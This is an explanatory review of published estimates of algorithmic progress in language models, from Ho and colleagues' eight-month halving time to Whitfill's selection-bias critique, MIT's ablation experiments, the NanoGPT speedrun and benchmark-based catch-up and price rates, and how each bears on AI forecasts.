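Both versions of the paper give a central figure of about eight months. The preprint gives a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, or 0.26 to 0.72 OOM a year. The version published at the NeurIPS conference later that year gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, or 0.16 to 1.8 OOM a year. The second interval is much wider, despite its lower confidence level, because it measures something else.

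| Version | Estimate based on | Halving time | Interval | OOM per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | Preferred formula | 8.4 months | 4.5 to 14.3 months (95%) | 0.43 (0.25 to 0.80) |
| Preprint | Ten best fits | 7.8 months | 1.5 to 17.6 months (95%) | 0.46 (0.21 to 2.4) |
| NeurIPS | Preferred formula | 6.1 months | 3.3 to 11.3 months (90%) | 0.59 (0.32 to 1.1) |
| NeurIPS | One fit for each type of formula | 7.5 months | 1.7 to 22.5 months (90%) | 0.48 (0.16 to 2.1) |

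The preprint's interval of 5 to 14 months assumes that the preferred formula is correct. The later interval of 2 to 22 months also covers uncertainty about which formula to use. Between the two versions, Ho and colleagues corrected errors in their data and began combining a wider variety of formulas, some of which had predicted held-out models less well. Forecasters should generally use the wider interval, since nobody knows which formula is right.

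For the 6 OOM gap in the earlier example, with physical compute growing at 0.653 OOM a year, the preprint's interval gives a wait of 4.4 to 6.6 years and the NeurIPS interval gives 2.4 to 7.3 years. The upper bounds differ by less than a year. Most of the extra width comes from the shorter halving times in the NeurIPS interval, and Ho and colleagues said there was reason to be sceptical of halving times that short.

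The team repeated the analysis in several ways. Allowing for differences in vocabulary size gave 5.5 months, and allowing for correlation between models from the same paper gave 4.5 months. Some developers train on the same text many times, and counting every repetition as new data made more difference, giving a median of 3.0 months. When the researchers also assumed a single pass wherever a paper didn't report the number, the interval included negative values, so the fit no longer showed statistically significant progress. They had good reason to reject this definition of training data, because repeated text helps less each time, but the results show how much the estimate depends on how D is measured.

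They also tried a simpler approach that needs no scaling law, comparing the compute used by an earlier model with that used by later models that matched its performance. In the NeurIPS version, the compute needed to match Megatron-LM, a 2019 model, halved every 11.7 months, and the compute needed to match ALiBi, a later model, halved every 16.6 months. These figures rest on a handful of models, and in the preprint the same approach gave halving times from 5.9 to 14.9 months. Still, the NeurIPS figures are equivalent to 0.31 and 0.22 OOM a year, clearly slower than the headline rate.

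Changes in how researchers tested their models may have inflated estimates of progress. Newer models can usually read more text at once, which makes the next word easier to predict. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that the reduction in loss from longer contexts was 10% to 60% as large as the reduction from all algorithmic progress. Whether to subtract this gain is debatable, since handling long texts was itself a goal of algorithmic research.

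A more serious limitation for forecasts of transformative AI is how little compute most of the models were trained with. About 80% of those with known training compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. GPT-4 used about 2,000 times the top of that range. Applying the eight-month rate to future training runs assumes that it holds at scales well beyond most of the data.

### Compute, algorithms and changes in the rate

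If the estimated rate held from 2014 to 2023, better algorithms improved performance as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period. In orders of magnitude, algorithms contributed 4.3 and physical compute contributed 6, so physical compute accounts for nearly 60% of the growth in effective compute. The 22,000-fold figure comes from extrapolating the rate over nine years, and Ho and colleagues warned that no pair of models in their dataset shows a gain of even 10,000-fold.

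The team also estimated how much of the improvement in performance came from compute and how much from algorithms. The split depends on whether one imagines giving an old model more compute first or better algorithms first, so the team used Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages over all the possible orders. By this measure, larger models and datasets produced 60% to 95% of the gains and algorithms produced 5% to 40%.

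Algorithms' share of the improvement in language models fell over time. They account for 44% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 LSTM, a more advanced recurrent design, but only 7% of the improvement from a 2018 transformer to GPT-3. Erdil and Besiroglu found a similar decline in image recognition, from 71% between AlexNet and the later classifier ResNeXt-101 to 25% between ResNeXt-101 and its successor BiT-L.

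The share of progress from algorithms would have fallen even if algorithms had kept improving at the same rate, because developers started to increase compute much faster around 2018. To test whether the rate itself changed, Ho and colleagues let it differ before and after a cutoff year, and tried each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after the cutoff in every case, but the difference was small except with the 2017 cutoff. They concluded that there was no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, and that their data were too limited to rule out smaller changes.

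This test gives forecasters little evidence about whether the rate is decaying. It is designed to detect a single jump, while a gradual slowdown would lower the rate over many years, and the data end in 2023. Erdil and Besiroglu likewise assumed a constant rate because they had too few models to estimate one for each year, and they cautioned readers not to conclude that progress had been constant.

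There is also evidence that progress was uneven. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer was equivalent to a 9.6-fold increase in compute at 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% interval from 4.3 to 34.5. That is nearly a quarter of all algorithmic progress, measured in OOM, over nine years. Without the transformer, the rate would have been about 0.37 OOM a year instead of 0.48. The researchers tried to check this by fitting the formula only to non-transformer models, but there were too few for a useful estimate.

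### Selection bias

The formula makes algorithmic quality depend only on the date, as if every developer in a given year had the same methods. Parker Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this could seriously distort the estimate. Some developers have better algorithms than others, and they can see this in small experiments before deciding how much compute and data to use for a full training run. Scale is then correlated with algorithmic quality, and the statistical analysis can't separate their effects because it doesn't measure the quality of each developer's algorithms.

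To show the direction of the error, Whitfill keeps only the data term. Taking logarithms gives

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year × (Y − Y0) − β ε

Here β is the data exponent, called β_data above, and ε is how far a developer's algorithms are ahead of or behind the trend for that year. The true rate of progress is β_year/β. Ho and colleagues' method leaves out ε, which does not bias the estimate if ε is unrelated to the amount of data.

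If developers with better algorithms also use more data, their low losses make data look more powerful than it is, and the estimate of β is too high. Because datasets also grow from year to year, too much of the improvement over time is then attributed to data rather than algorithms, and the estimated rate of algorithmic progress is too low. If developers with better algorithms use less data, the estimate of β is too low and algorithmic progress looks too fast.

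Better algorithms could plausibly go with either larger or smaller scale. The companies with the largest datasets may also have the most skilled engineers, but a company whose algorithms already put it ahead has less need to scale up. Ho and colleagues' dataset gives some reason to suspect the second pattern, because many of the early models used only the benchmark's own small training set, so researchers could improve their results mainly through better algorithms.

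Whitfill then simulated the problem using the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' data. In the simulation, the true rate of progress was 45% a year, a halving time of about 18 months. With a correlation of 0.5 between data and algorithmic quality, the method gave only 16.5% a year. With a correlation of −0.5, it gave 93%, a halving time of about 9 months. That is very close to the preprint's estimate of 90% a year for effective data, so a moderate negative correlation could make an 18-month halving time look like the published one. Whitfill cautions that the exact numbers depend on how much algorithmic quality is assumed to vary between developers.

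The errors are large because training sets were growing quickly. Rearranging Whitfill's expression for the bias gives

estimated r + g = (r + g) × V / (V + c)

where r is the true rate of algorithmic progress, g is the yearly growth of ln D, V is the variance of ln D around its time trend, and c is the covariance between ln D and ε. The error applies to the sum of r and g. But g is known from the data, so the whole error ends up in the estimate of r. The two simulated results imply that g was about 0.95, meaning that datasets grew about 2.6-fold a year, and that c was about a quarter of V in size.

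Whitfill also offers tentative evidence about the real bias. Experiments that keep the algorithms fixed give a data exponent of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. The rate of progress is β_year divided by β, so replacing 0.04 with 0.37 would make it about nine times slower. An eight-month halving time would become about six years, and algorithms would add only 0.5 OOM over a decade instead of 4.5. Whitfill calls this "very much a first-pass argument", because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

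Selection bias probably can't explain the whole difference. In Whitfill's simplified model, the ratio of the true exponent to the estimated one equals V / (V + c), and it would have to be about nine to do so. The preprint's estimate of r + g is 1.85 (0.90 + 0.95), so the true value would be a ninth of that, or about 0.2. With g at 0.95, the true r would be about −0.75, which would mean that algorithms got much worse every year.

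Much of the gap may arise because Ho and colleagues' formula omits the irreducible loss, E. The experimental exponent describes how quickly the data term shrinks in a formula that includes E. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with a billion parameters and 10 billion training tokens has a loss of about 2.63, of which the data term is 0.46. Adding 1% more data reduces the data term by 0.37% but the total loss by only 0.06%. A formula without E will therefore tend to have much smaller exponents.

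Ho and colleagues considered this explanation and gave it little weight, because their exponents hardly changed when they added a floor. However, their fit put the floor for WikiText-103 at about zero, so the check wasn't very informative. They thought the difference was due to the range of model sizes in their data, where the competing scaling laws have similar slopes. If leaving out the floor reduces β_year and β_data by similar proportions, their ratio stays about the same and the ninefold correction is wrong. A twofold overestimate is still quite possible, and so is an underestimate.

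In the 2026 essay, Ho agreed that developers clearly differ in the quality of their algorithms and data, and called Whitfill's criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Whitfill had also found a bug in the original code, but fixing it changed the results little. Ho still thinks the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, with a best guess of tenfold once post-training is included.

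Part of Ho's case is that several different methods give fast rates. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Whitfill's argument applies to almost any estimate based on models that developers chose to train. Ho also compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model trained with about the same compute. The newer model does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and Ho estimates that this improvement corresponds to a two- to fivefold efficiency gain each year (0.30 to 0.70 OOM). Because compute is similar, this comparison depends less on separating scale from algorithms. But it uses one benchmark, and the gain includes better training data and any preparation aimed at that kind of test.

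Whitfill suggests looking for something that changed developers' compute without affecting the quality of their algorithms, such as an outside shock to the supply of compute. The other remedy is to run experiments in which researchers set both the compute and the algorithms.

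## Controlled training experiments

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT ran such experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025, revised November 2026). They trained small language models with older and newer methods on the same web text and measured how much compute each needed to reach a given loss. This design avoids the selection bias Whitfill described, but the experiments were very small. The final ones took three days on eight V100 GPUs.

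Earlier studies gave each innovation a single compute-equivalent gain. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as a function of compute, f(C). If the old method uses C FLOP, the new one reaches the same loss with C/f(C) FLOP. The gain is the same at every scale if f is constant. If f grows with C, the innovation is a scale-dependent improvement, and its gain rises as developers train larger models, even if the algorithm stays the same.

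### Removing one innovation at a time

In an ablation, researchers remove one component from a system to see how much it contributed. The MIT team started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, swapped single components for alternatives, and retuned the learning rate each time. They compared the variants at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them reached.

| Newer component | Alternative | Compute-equivalent gain |
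|---|---|---|
| Normalisation (rescaling the signals inside the model) before each layer | Normalisation after each layer | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a method for adjusting parameters during training | SGD, a simpler method | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm, a simplified form of normalisation | Layer normalisation | 1.09× |
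| Cosine schedule for the learning rate | Other common schedules | Under 1.05× |

Researchers usually assume that efficiency gains multiply, so that a twofold and a threefold improvement together give a sixfold one. To test this, the team built a "retro" transformer that combined the older activation function, normalisation, word-order encoding and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the gains from each change predicted that the modern transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but the measured figure was only 1.33. The team also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the older recurrent design, and measured a 7.9-fold gain where multiplication predicted 21.7-fold.

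An old component may do unusually badly in a model whose other parts are new. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Someone who tested engines this way would overestimate how much engines had improved.

The size of the shortfall depends on how one measures it. The gains of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to many training runs. Individual training curves give 2.7 and 5.9 instead, so the shortfall among the transformer components could be fairly small. The shortfall in the LSTM comparison is large by either method. Adding up the gains that separate papers report for different innovations will therefore tend to overstate progress.

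An earlier experiment at the University of Chicago also found modest gains from small changes. Josephson's team tested several innovations on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters (*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, 2025). Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together gave about a 3.5-fold gain. FlashAttention computes part of the transformer faster without reducing the number of operations, so the gain in FLOP may be smaller.

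### Training LSTMs and transformers at several sizes

If these small changes accounted for all algorithmic progress, algorithms would have improved far less than the statistical estimates imply. The MIT team therefore tested whether some gains grow with scale. They trained modern and retro transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million. The LSTMs had a single layer because adding a second made them worse at every scale.

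For each family, the researchers took the lowest loss achieved at each amount of compute and fitted

L = 1.9 + K / C^γ

where 1.9 is the irreducible loss. A larger γ means that the loss falls faster as compute grows.

| Family | K | γ |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |

An LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4. The gap widens because the two architectures have different values of γ. To match a transformer trained with C FLOP, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The transformer's advantage is the ratio of the two amounts, so it grows as C^0.39, or by a factor of about 2.4 for each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute.

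The modern and retro transformers have almost the same γ, and the same calculation gives a factor of only 1.1 for each tenfold increase. Replacing AdamW with SGD also had little effect on the slope. Among the changes the team tested in training runs, only the move from LSTMs to transformers clearly became more valuable with scale.

Josephson's team had drawn a similar but stricter distinction. They called an advance compute-dependent if it gave little benefit, or even did harm, at small scale. By that definition, the transformer's advantage should nearly vanish in small models, yet Gundlach and colleagues found a nearly eightfold gain in models with only a few million parameters.

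A second scale-dependent improvement is a better balance between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer following their rule would use about 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as many tokens. The later Chinchilla rule increases both by about the same factor. Gundlach and colleagues used DeepMind's original scaling law to calculate how much compute the Chinchilla rule saves compared with Kaplan's. Their formula gives almost no saving at 10^19 FLOP, a factor of 1.8 at 10^21, and a factor of 7.3 at 10^23.

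This calculation assumes that developers balanced model size and training data by Kaplan's rule before 2022 and by Chinchilla's afterwards. The team acknowledges that for many models, nobody outside the company knows how the developers chose this balance. The calculation also uses the fitted values that Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected.

### Rebuilding the total for 2023

To compare these results with the historical trend, the team assumed that a typical run's compute in each year followed the trend for notable models, whose training compute grew 4.1-fold a year. They then extended their fitted curves to the compute level that this trend gives for 2023.

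| Change | Gain in 2023 | OOM | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, scaled by Kaplan's rule | 352× | 2.55 | Training runs, extrapolated |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 0.57 | Calculation from a scaling law |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 0.41 | Ablations and published results |
| Total | about 3,360× | 3.53 | |

The last group includes a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. That figure comes from other teams' work, because such models are hard to train well at small scale. Measured in orders of magnitude, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total.

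A 3,360-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 is equivalent to 2.1-fold a year, or 0.32 OOM, with a halving time of about 11 months. Earlier versions gave a total of 6,930, which also appears in the abstract for the 2026 ICML conference. The revision roughly halved the total but lowered the yearly rate only from 0.35 to 0.32 OOM.

Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold gain is 6.5 times the revised total. Gundlach and colleagues treat both totals as covering 2012 to 2023, but Ho and colleagues obtained theirs by extrapolating over nine years. Their gain is therefore 0.48 orders of magnitude a year, against 0.32 for the revised total, which is a wider gap than if both totals covered the same period.

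Some of the gap may come from innovations that the MIT team left out because the evidence was too uncertain. Published work suggests gains of up to 1.68x from better tokenisers and up to about 3x from better data. Multiplying the total by both would raise it to about 17,000x, but this is an upper estimate because combined gains tend to be smaller than the product of the individual gains.

"2023" here also refers to a training run much smaller than the largest of that year. By the paper's formula, a Chinchilla gain of 3.7 corresponds to a run of about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and GPT-4 used roughly 1,500 times as much compute. If the fitted curves held at that scale, GPT-4's gain over an LSTM would be larger than the table shows.

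### How much weight the total can bear

Most of the total depends on extrapolating two lines far beyond the data. The largest transformers in the revised experiments used around 10^17 FLOP, about five orders of magnitude less than the 2023 runs. Anson Ho, in his essay for Epoch AI, raised this objection to the first version, which extrapolated over a similar distance. Gains might depend on scale over some ranges of compute but not others.

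The team tested how sensitive the result is by changing the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction. When they kept the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they kept the coefficient K fixed instead, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold, but those curves no longer fit the measured losses, so the first range is more informative. It corresponds to 0.24 to 0.41 OOM a year, a much smaller uncertainty than the totals suggest. It also includes Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold gain, so the experiments don't rule out that older total.

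The LSTM curve is probably the weakest part. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but very few have tried to do so with LSTMs. Small choices can matter a lot. When the team turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, one LSTM's loss fell from 6.5 to 5.9. Gundlach and colleagues accept that more careful tuning at every size might give LSTMs a steeper slope, which would reduce the 352-fold gain.

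The statistical evidence also points to a smaller gain. Ho and colleagues estimate the transformer's gain at 9.6-fold at 10^25 FLOP, where the experimental curves imply far more than 352-fold. These estimates are incompatible, and both are weak. The statistical estimate is weak because few old models reached a large scale, and the experimental one because it extends a trend from tiny models.

The experiments also leave out several kinds of progress. Every model was trained on sequences of only 128 tokens, so the experiments barely test methods for handling long documents. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, thinks these methods are very important, though he can't quantify their effect. He was puzzled that the first version of the paper explained nearly all of Ho and colleagues' estimate without them, and suspected minor inaccuracies elsewhere. The total in the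 revised version is lower, so the omitted kinds of progress could account for more of the estimate.

The team did not test better training data or post-training. Datasets are hard to compare by loss because some text is easier to predict. As further evidence that data quality matters, Ho cites the improvement in capabilities over the year before his essay, when training compute grew little. Better data can explain that improvement more easily than an algorithm whose benefit grows with compute.

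These missing kinds of progress might depend on scale too. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a 2026 essay from the research organisation Forethought, discusses reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which is the main method for training models to reason. A model has to solve some of the problems before training can reward it, so the method probably works badly in small models. Nobody has measured how the method's compute-equivalent gain changes with scale. Data filtering may show the opposite pattern, since one study found that it helps at small scale but eventually becomes harmful as compute grows.

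Forethought also disputes the twofold gain attributed to mixture-of-experts. One study estimated a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP, and in both the gain kept growing with compute. Using the sevenfold estimate would raise the 2023 total to nearly 12,000 and further increase the share due to scale-dependent improvements.

### The choice of reference algorithm

When efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older algorithm is used for comparison. The MIT team imagines a series of modern transformers with mixture-of-experts, each trained with more compute than the last but otherwise identical. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year (0.21 orders of magnitude) relative to LSTMs, but by 0% relative to dense transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, because they are always twice as efficient as dense transformers.

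The 63% comes entirely from larger training runs. We can check it roughly with the revised curves, on which the transformer's advantage grows as C^0.39. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the advantage grows by a factor of 4.1^0.39, or about 1.7, a year. A researcher who compared each year's model with an LSTM would report steady algorithmic progress even if nobody had discovered anything since the transformer.

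This is why Byrnes regards the eight-month halving time as mostly an artefact. He estimates that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the core learning algorithm have raised efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. His estimate multiplies a factor of 3 for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5 for the small changes in the MIT study, and 2 for other tricks that the study left out. The last factor is a guess, and Byrnes says he isn't an expert. His 30% is close to the rate Cotra assumed in 2020 for different reasons.

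Comparing old and new algorithms at one fixed scale also removes the effect of growing compute. Using the first version's results, Forethought reports a 21,400-fold gain between 2017 and 2025 at the compute levels developers reached, but a 155-fold gain at a constant 10^18 FLOP. The halving time is about 13 months at the fixed scale, compared with about 7 months at the levels developers reached. Most of the gain at 10^18 FLOP comes from the switch to transformers, without which the halving time would be much longer.

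### A competition with a fixed model size

Hans Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) estimates progress at small scale from a different source, the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition that began in 2024. Contestants all use eight H100 chips and compete to train a model with about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed dataset in the shortest time. Each record comes with its code changes, training curve and time.

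The competition measures time, but forecasters need to know the number of operations, so Gundlach used the AI systems Claude and Codex to estimate how many tokens and FLOP each record had used. Nearly all the speed-up came from using fewer operations. Faster software and better use of the chips contributed a factor of about 1.1 over the life of the competition. The starting code was already well optimised, however, so such gains may have been larger in earlier years.

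Together, the records reduced the compute needed by a factor of roughly 30. Gundlach spreads this over the seven years from GPT-2's release in 2019 to 2026 and gets 1.6-fold a year (0.21 OOM), a halving time of about 17 months. This rate depends heavily on the choice of seven years, because contestants made the gains in about two years, starting from a 2024 reimplementation of GPT-2. Dividing by seven is reasonable if that code was about as efficient as 2019 methods and contestants mostly applied ideas that researchers had found since then. To the extent that contestants discovered new ideas, recent progress on this task has been faster than 1.6-fold a year.

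The speedrun rate is almost the same as the 1.58-fold a year that Gundlach derives from the MIT experiments at 10^18 FLOP, and he calls the match suspiciously close. He gets 1.58 by spreading a 155-fold gain over 11 years, which gives a halving time of 18 months. Forethought spreads the same gain over eight years and gets 13 months. The two rates also differ when he compares the same years. Between 2019 and 2023, after the invention of the transformer, the experiments give a total gain of 2.85-fold, while the speedrun rate implies 6.77-fold.

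Gundlach offers several explanations for the gap between the speedrun and MIT estimates. Contestants may have tuned their methods too closely to this one task, and some of their tricks may not work in larger models. Both would make the speedrun estimate too high for a forecast of large training runs. His team may also have missed some real innovations, which would make the MIT estimate too low. Gains in the competition were slightly larger for small models than for bigger ones, which is some evidence that the tricks may not all work in larger models.

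The speedrun fixes the model size and data, so it can't measure improvements that need larger models or better text. Adding a rough allowance for better data and better use of data raises the estimate to about 2.2-fold a year, or 0.34 OOM.

### Extrapolating the historical rate

A forecaster has to state the compute requirement and the rate of algorithmic progress relative to the same baseline algorithms. Barnett's requirement, for instance, assumes 2023 algorithms and uses a scaling law that already includes the transformer's steeper slope. Adding the transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs to the rate of progress would count the same improvement twice and make the forecast date too early. The rate should include only improvements over 2023 algorithms, measured at the scale of the future training run.

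Based on the MIT results, a forecaster who stated a requirement in LSTM compute in 2012 would have seen algorithms contribute 3.53 OOM by 2023, or 0.32 OOM a year. One who stated it in 2017 in terms of the early transformer, scaled by Kaplan's rule, would have seen a gain of only 9.6-fold (3.7 × 2.6), or 0.16 OOM a year, which halves the requirement every 22 months. Including a threefold gain from better data would raise the second rate to 0.24 OOM a year.

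Closing the 6 OOM gap used earlier takes 6.2 years at the first rate and 7.3 years at the second, compared with 5.4 years at the eight-month halving time.

The two rates differ because the transformer arrived in the first period and was already the baseline in the second. A forecast for the next decade therefore depends on whether researchers find another improvement of that size. One such discovery in 11 years is too little evidence to reliably estimate how often they occur, but it suggests that a constant rate describes the uncertainty poorly. A simulation could instead combine a slow, steady rate with some chance of a sudden gain of tenfold or more. This would produce more very early and very late dates than a constant rate with the same average.

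The problem may be smaller for the figures AI companies use internally. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers whether algorithms could improve rapidly while training compute stays fixed. He agrees that scale dependence makes historical rates too high to apply to that case. But he guesses that companies compare each new model with their own methods from about a year earlier, which leaves little time for compute growth to inflate the result.

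He illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3. If it had trained the new model with only 10^25 FLOP, matching that model with the old methods might have taken 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a gain of 2.5. The reported rate would be 0.52 OOM a year, compared with 0.40 at fixed compute.

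The MIT curves suggest that a difference of this size is plausible. If compute triples in a year, an innovation whose advantage grows with compute as fast as the transformer's did would look about 1.5 times more valuable at the end of the year than at the start. The apparent value of most innovations in the study would hardly change. Davidson's conclusion still depends on a guess about how companies measure progress, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle it. His argument gives little support to Ho and colleagues' estimate, which compares models across a decade.

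The larger of Davidson's two figures is the right one for a forecast in which compute keeps growing, because the new methods will run at the larger scale and the comparison is with recent algorithms rather than LSTMs.

Forethought gives a reason to doubt that any past rate of efficiency growth will continue. Some algorithms may become useful, or even noticeable, only above a certain amount of compute. As training runs grow, researchers can find a new set of possible improvements, which might be better or worse than the last. An algorithm that gives no measurable benefit at 10^27 FLOP could be very useful at 10^32, and experiments at 10^17 can't show how many such algorithms exist.

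## Comparisons of recent models by benchmark, data and price

Small training experiments leave out much of what AI companies have changed since 2023, such as post-training and the data they buy or generate, while released models include all of these changes. Researchers who compare released models report rates from about threefold to 60-fold a year, but several of these rates don't measure how quickly the largest training runs become more efficient.

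### One scale for many benchmarks

Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the leading models get close to full marks, so no single test covers a long period. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind therefore combined 38 benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models with

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and a model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. Two models can be compared without having taken the same test, as long as other models' results link their tests. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

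To find out how much of this came from better algorithms and data, the team assumed that

C = k ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is the benefit of more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Each family had four models of different sizes trained with the same methods, so the differences within a family should come from compute alone. This partly avoids the selection bias that Whitfill described, because differences between developers can't distort k.

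The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.39 units of capability. Among the models that set capability records, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. This is equivalent to 0.77 OOM a year, or a halving time of 4.7 months.

The result is very sensitive to k, which appears in the exponent:

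| Models used to estimate k | k | Efficiency gain per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× | 2× to 10× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1× to 10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7× to 50× |
| All models with known compute | 0.22 | 2.7× | 1.1× to 6.5× |

The team's overall range of 1× to 50× covers the first three rows. They were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Without it, the rate would be four- or fivefold a year. The last row is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so pooling them attributes some of the effect of algorithms to compute. A regression on compute and release date gave 20× a year, with an interval from 7× to 40×, but it has trouble separating the effects of the two variables because compute grew over time.

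The team also calculated the rate for the models with the highest b at each date, whether or not they set capability records. These improved about ninefold a year, with estimates from 3× to 40×. The sixfold figure is more relevant to a forecast of the first transformative system because it is based on the models that reached new capabilities.

Including distilled models gave an estimate of about fivefold a year, so distillation doesn't seem to explain the fast rate. However, companies often don't disclose whether a model was distilled, and some of the models the team kept may have been.

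Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are a bigger complication. Every model that set a capability record between October 2024 and the end of the study was a reasoning model. The capability frontier rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year afterwards. A reasoning model uses more compute each time it answers, but F includes only training compute, so the whole improvement appears in the formula as a gain in training efficiency.

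Companies may also train their models to do well on particular tests. To look for this, the team estimated capabilities separately from recent benchmarks for which a leading AI company had published a score and from those for which none had. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, or about 11 weeks of progress at the frontier, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the whole difference had built up over two years, correcting for it would lower the yearly gain from sixfold to about fourfold. The comparison can't detect broader targeting, such as training on large numbers of exam-style questions, because that would raise scores in both groups.

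### Catching up with existing models

A more direct way to measure efficiency is to choose a capability level and track how quickly the least compute needed to reach it falls. The Rosetta Stone team tried this as a check and found efficiency gains from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, but considered the method unreliable. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, efficiency would increase 244-million-fold in a year.

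Aaron Scher used the direct method for MIRI's December 2025 catch-up estimate. He took capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and training compute from Epoch AI's database. For each of several score thresholds, he selected the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model had, and fitted a line through their compute and release dates. The median slope was a 16-fold fall in compute a year (1.2 OOM). An average weighted toward the thresholds he trusted most was 57-fold (1.76 OOM), which he rounded to 60.

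Each line rests on only two to eight models, and seven of the twelve cover less than nine months. Their slopes range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. The steepest begins with Grok 3, which was trained with an unusually large amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the same threshold about a week later with far less compute, and no algorithmic breakthrough that week could explain the difference. When Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and another very large model, Llama 3.1-405B, the weighted average fell to 44-fold while the median stayed at 16-fold. The median is therefore the safer of his two results.

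Some lines also start too high. GPT-4 is the first model in the data to reach any of the four lowest thresholds, but weaker models with less compute had probably reached some of them earlier. Those models are missing from the data because their compute or score was unknown. Starting from GPT-4 makes the later fall in compute look larger than it was.

Scher deliberately included distilled models because anyone trying to match an existing model can train on its outputs. But estimates of training compute usually leave out the compute used for the larger "teacher" model, so they overstate how much compute distillation saves.

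Newer models have other advantages in this comparison. Their developers could train them for benchmarks that didn't exist when the older models came out, and test questions are more likely to have leaked into their training data. They can also use more compute at inference. Scher checked his result by comparing two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored higher than Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, despite using about an eleventh of the training compute. Part of that saving was offset at inference, because the newer model wrote roughly ten times as much text in answering the questions. Scher estimates that its benchmark run cost about $38, compared with $3.40 for the older model.

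Scher's best guess, which also draws on earlier studies, is 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. He intended it as a rate for catching up, which affects how soon smaller companies can copy an advanced system. Using it to forecast when the first transformative system will arrive would assume that the company building that system has access to every efficiency gain available to imitators.

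### Falling prices

The price of using AI has fallen at about the rate of these catch-up estimates. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), a report for Epoch AI, measured the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, that price has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found rates from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score.

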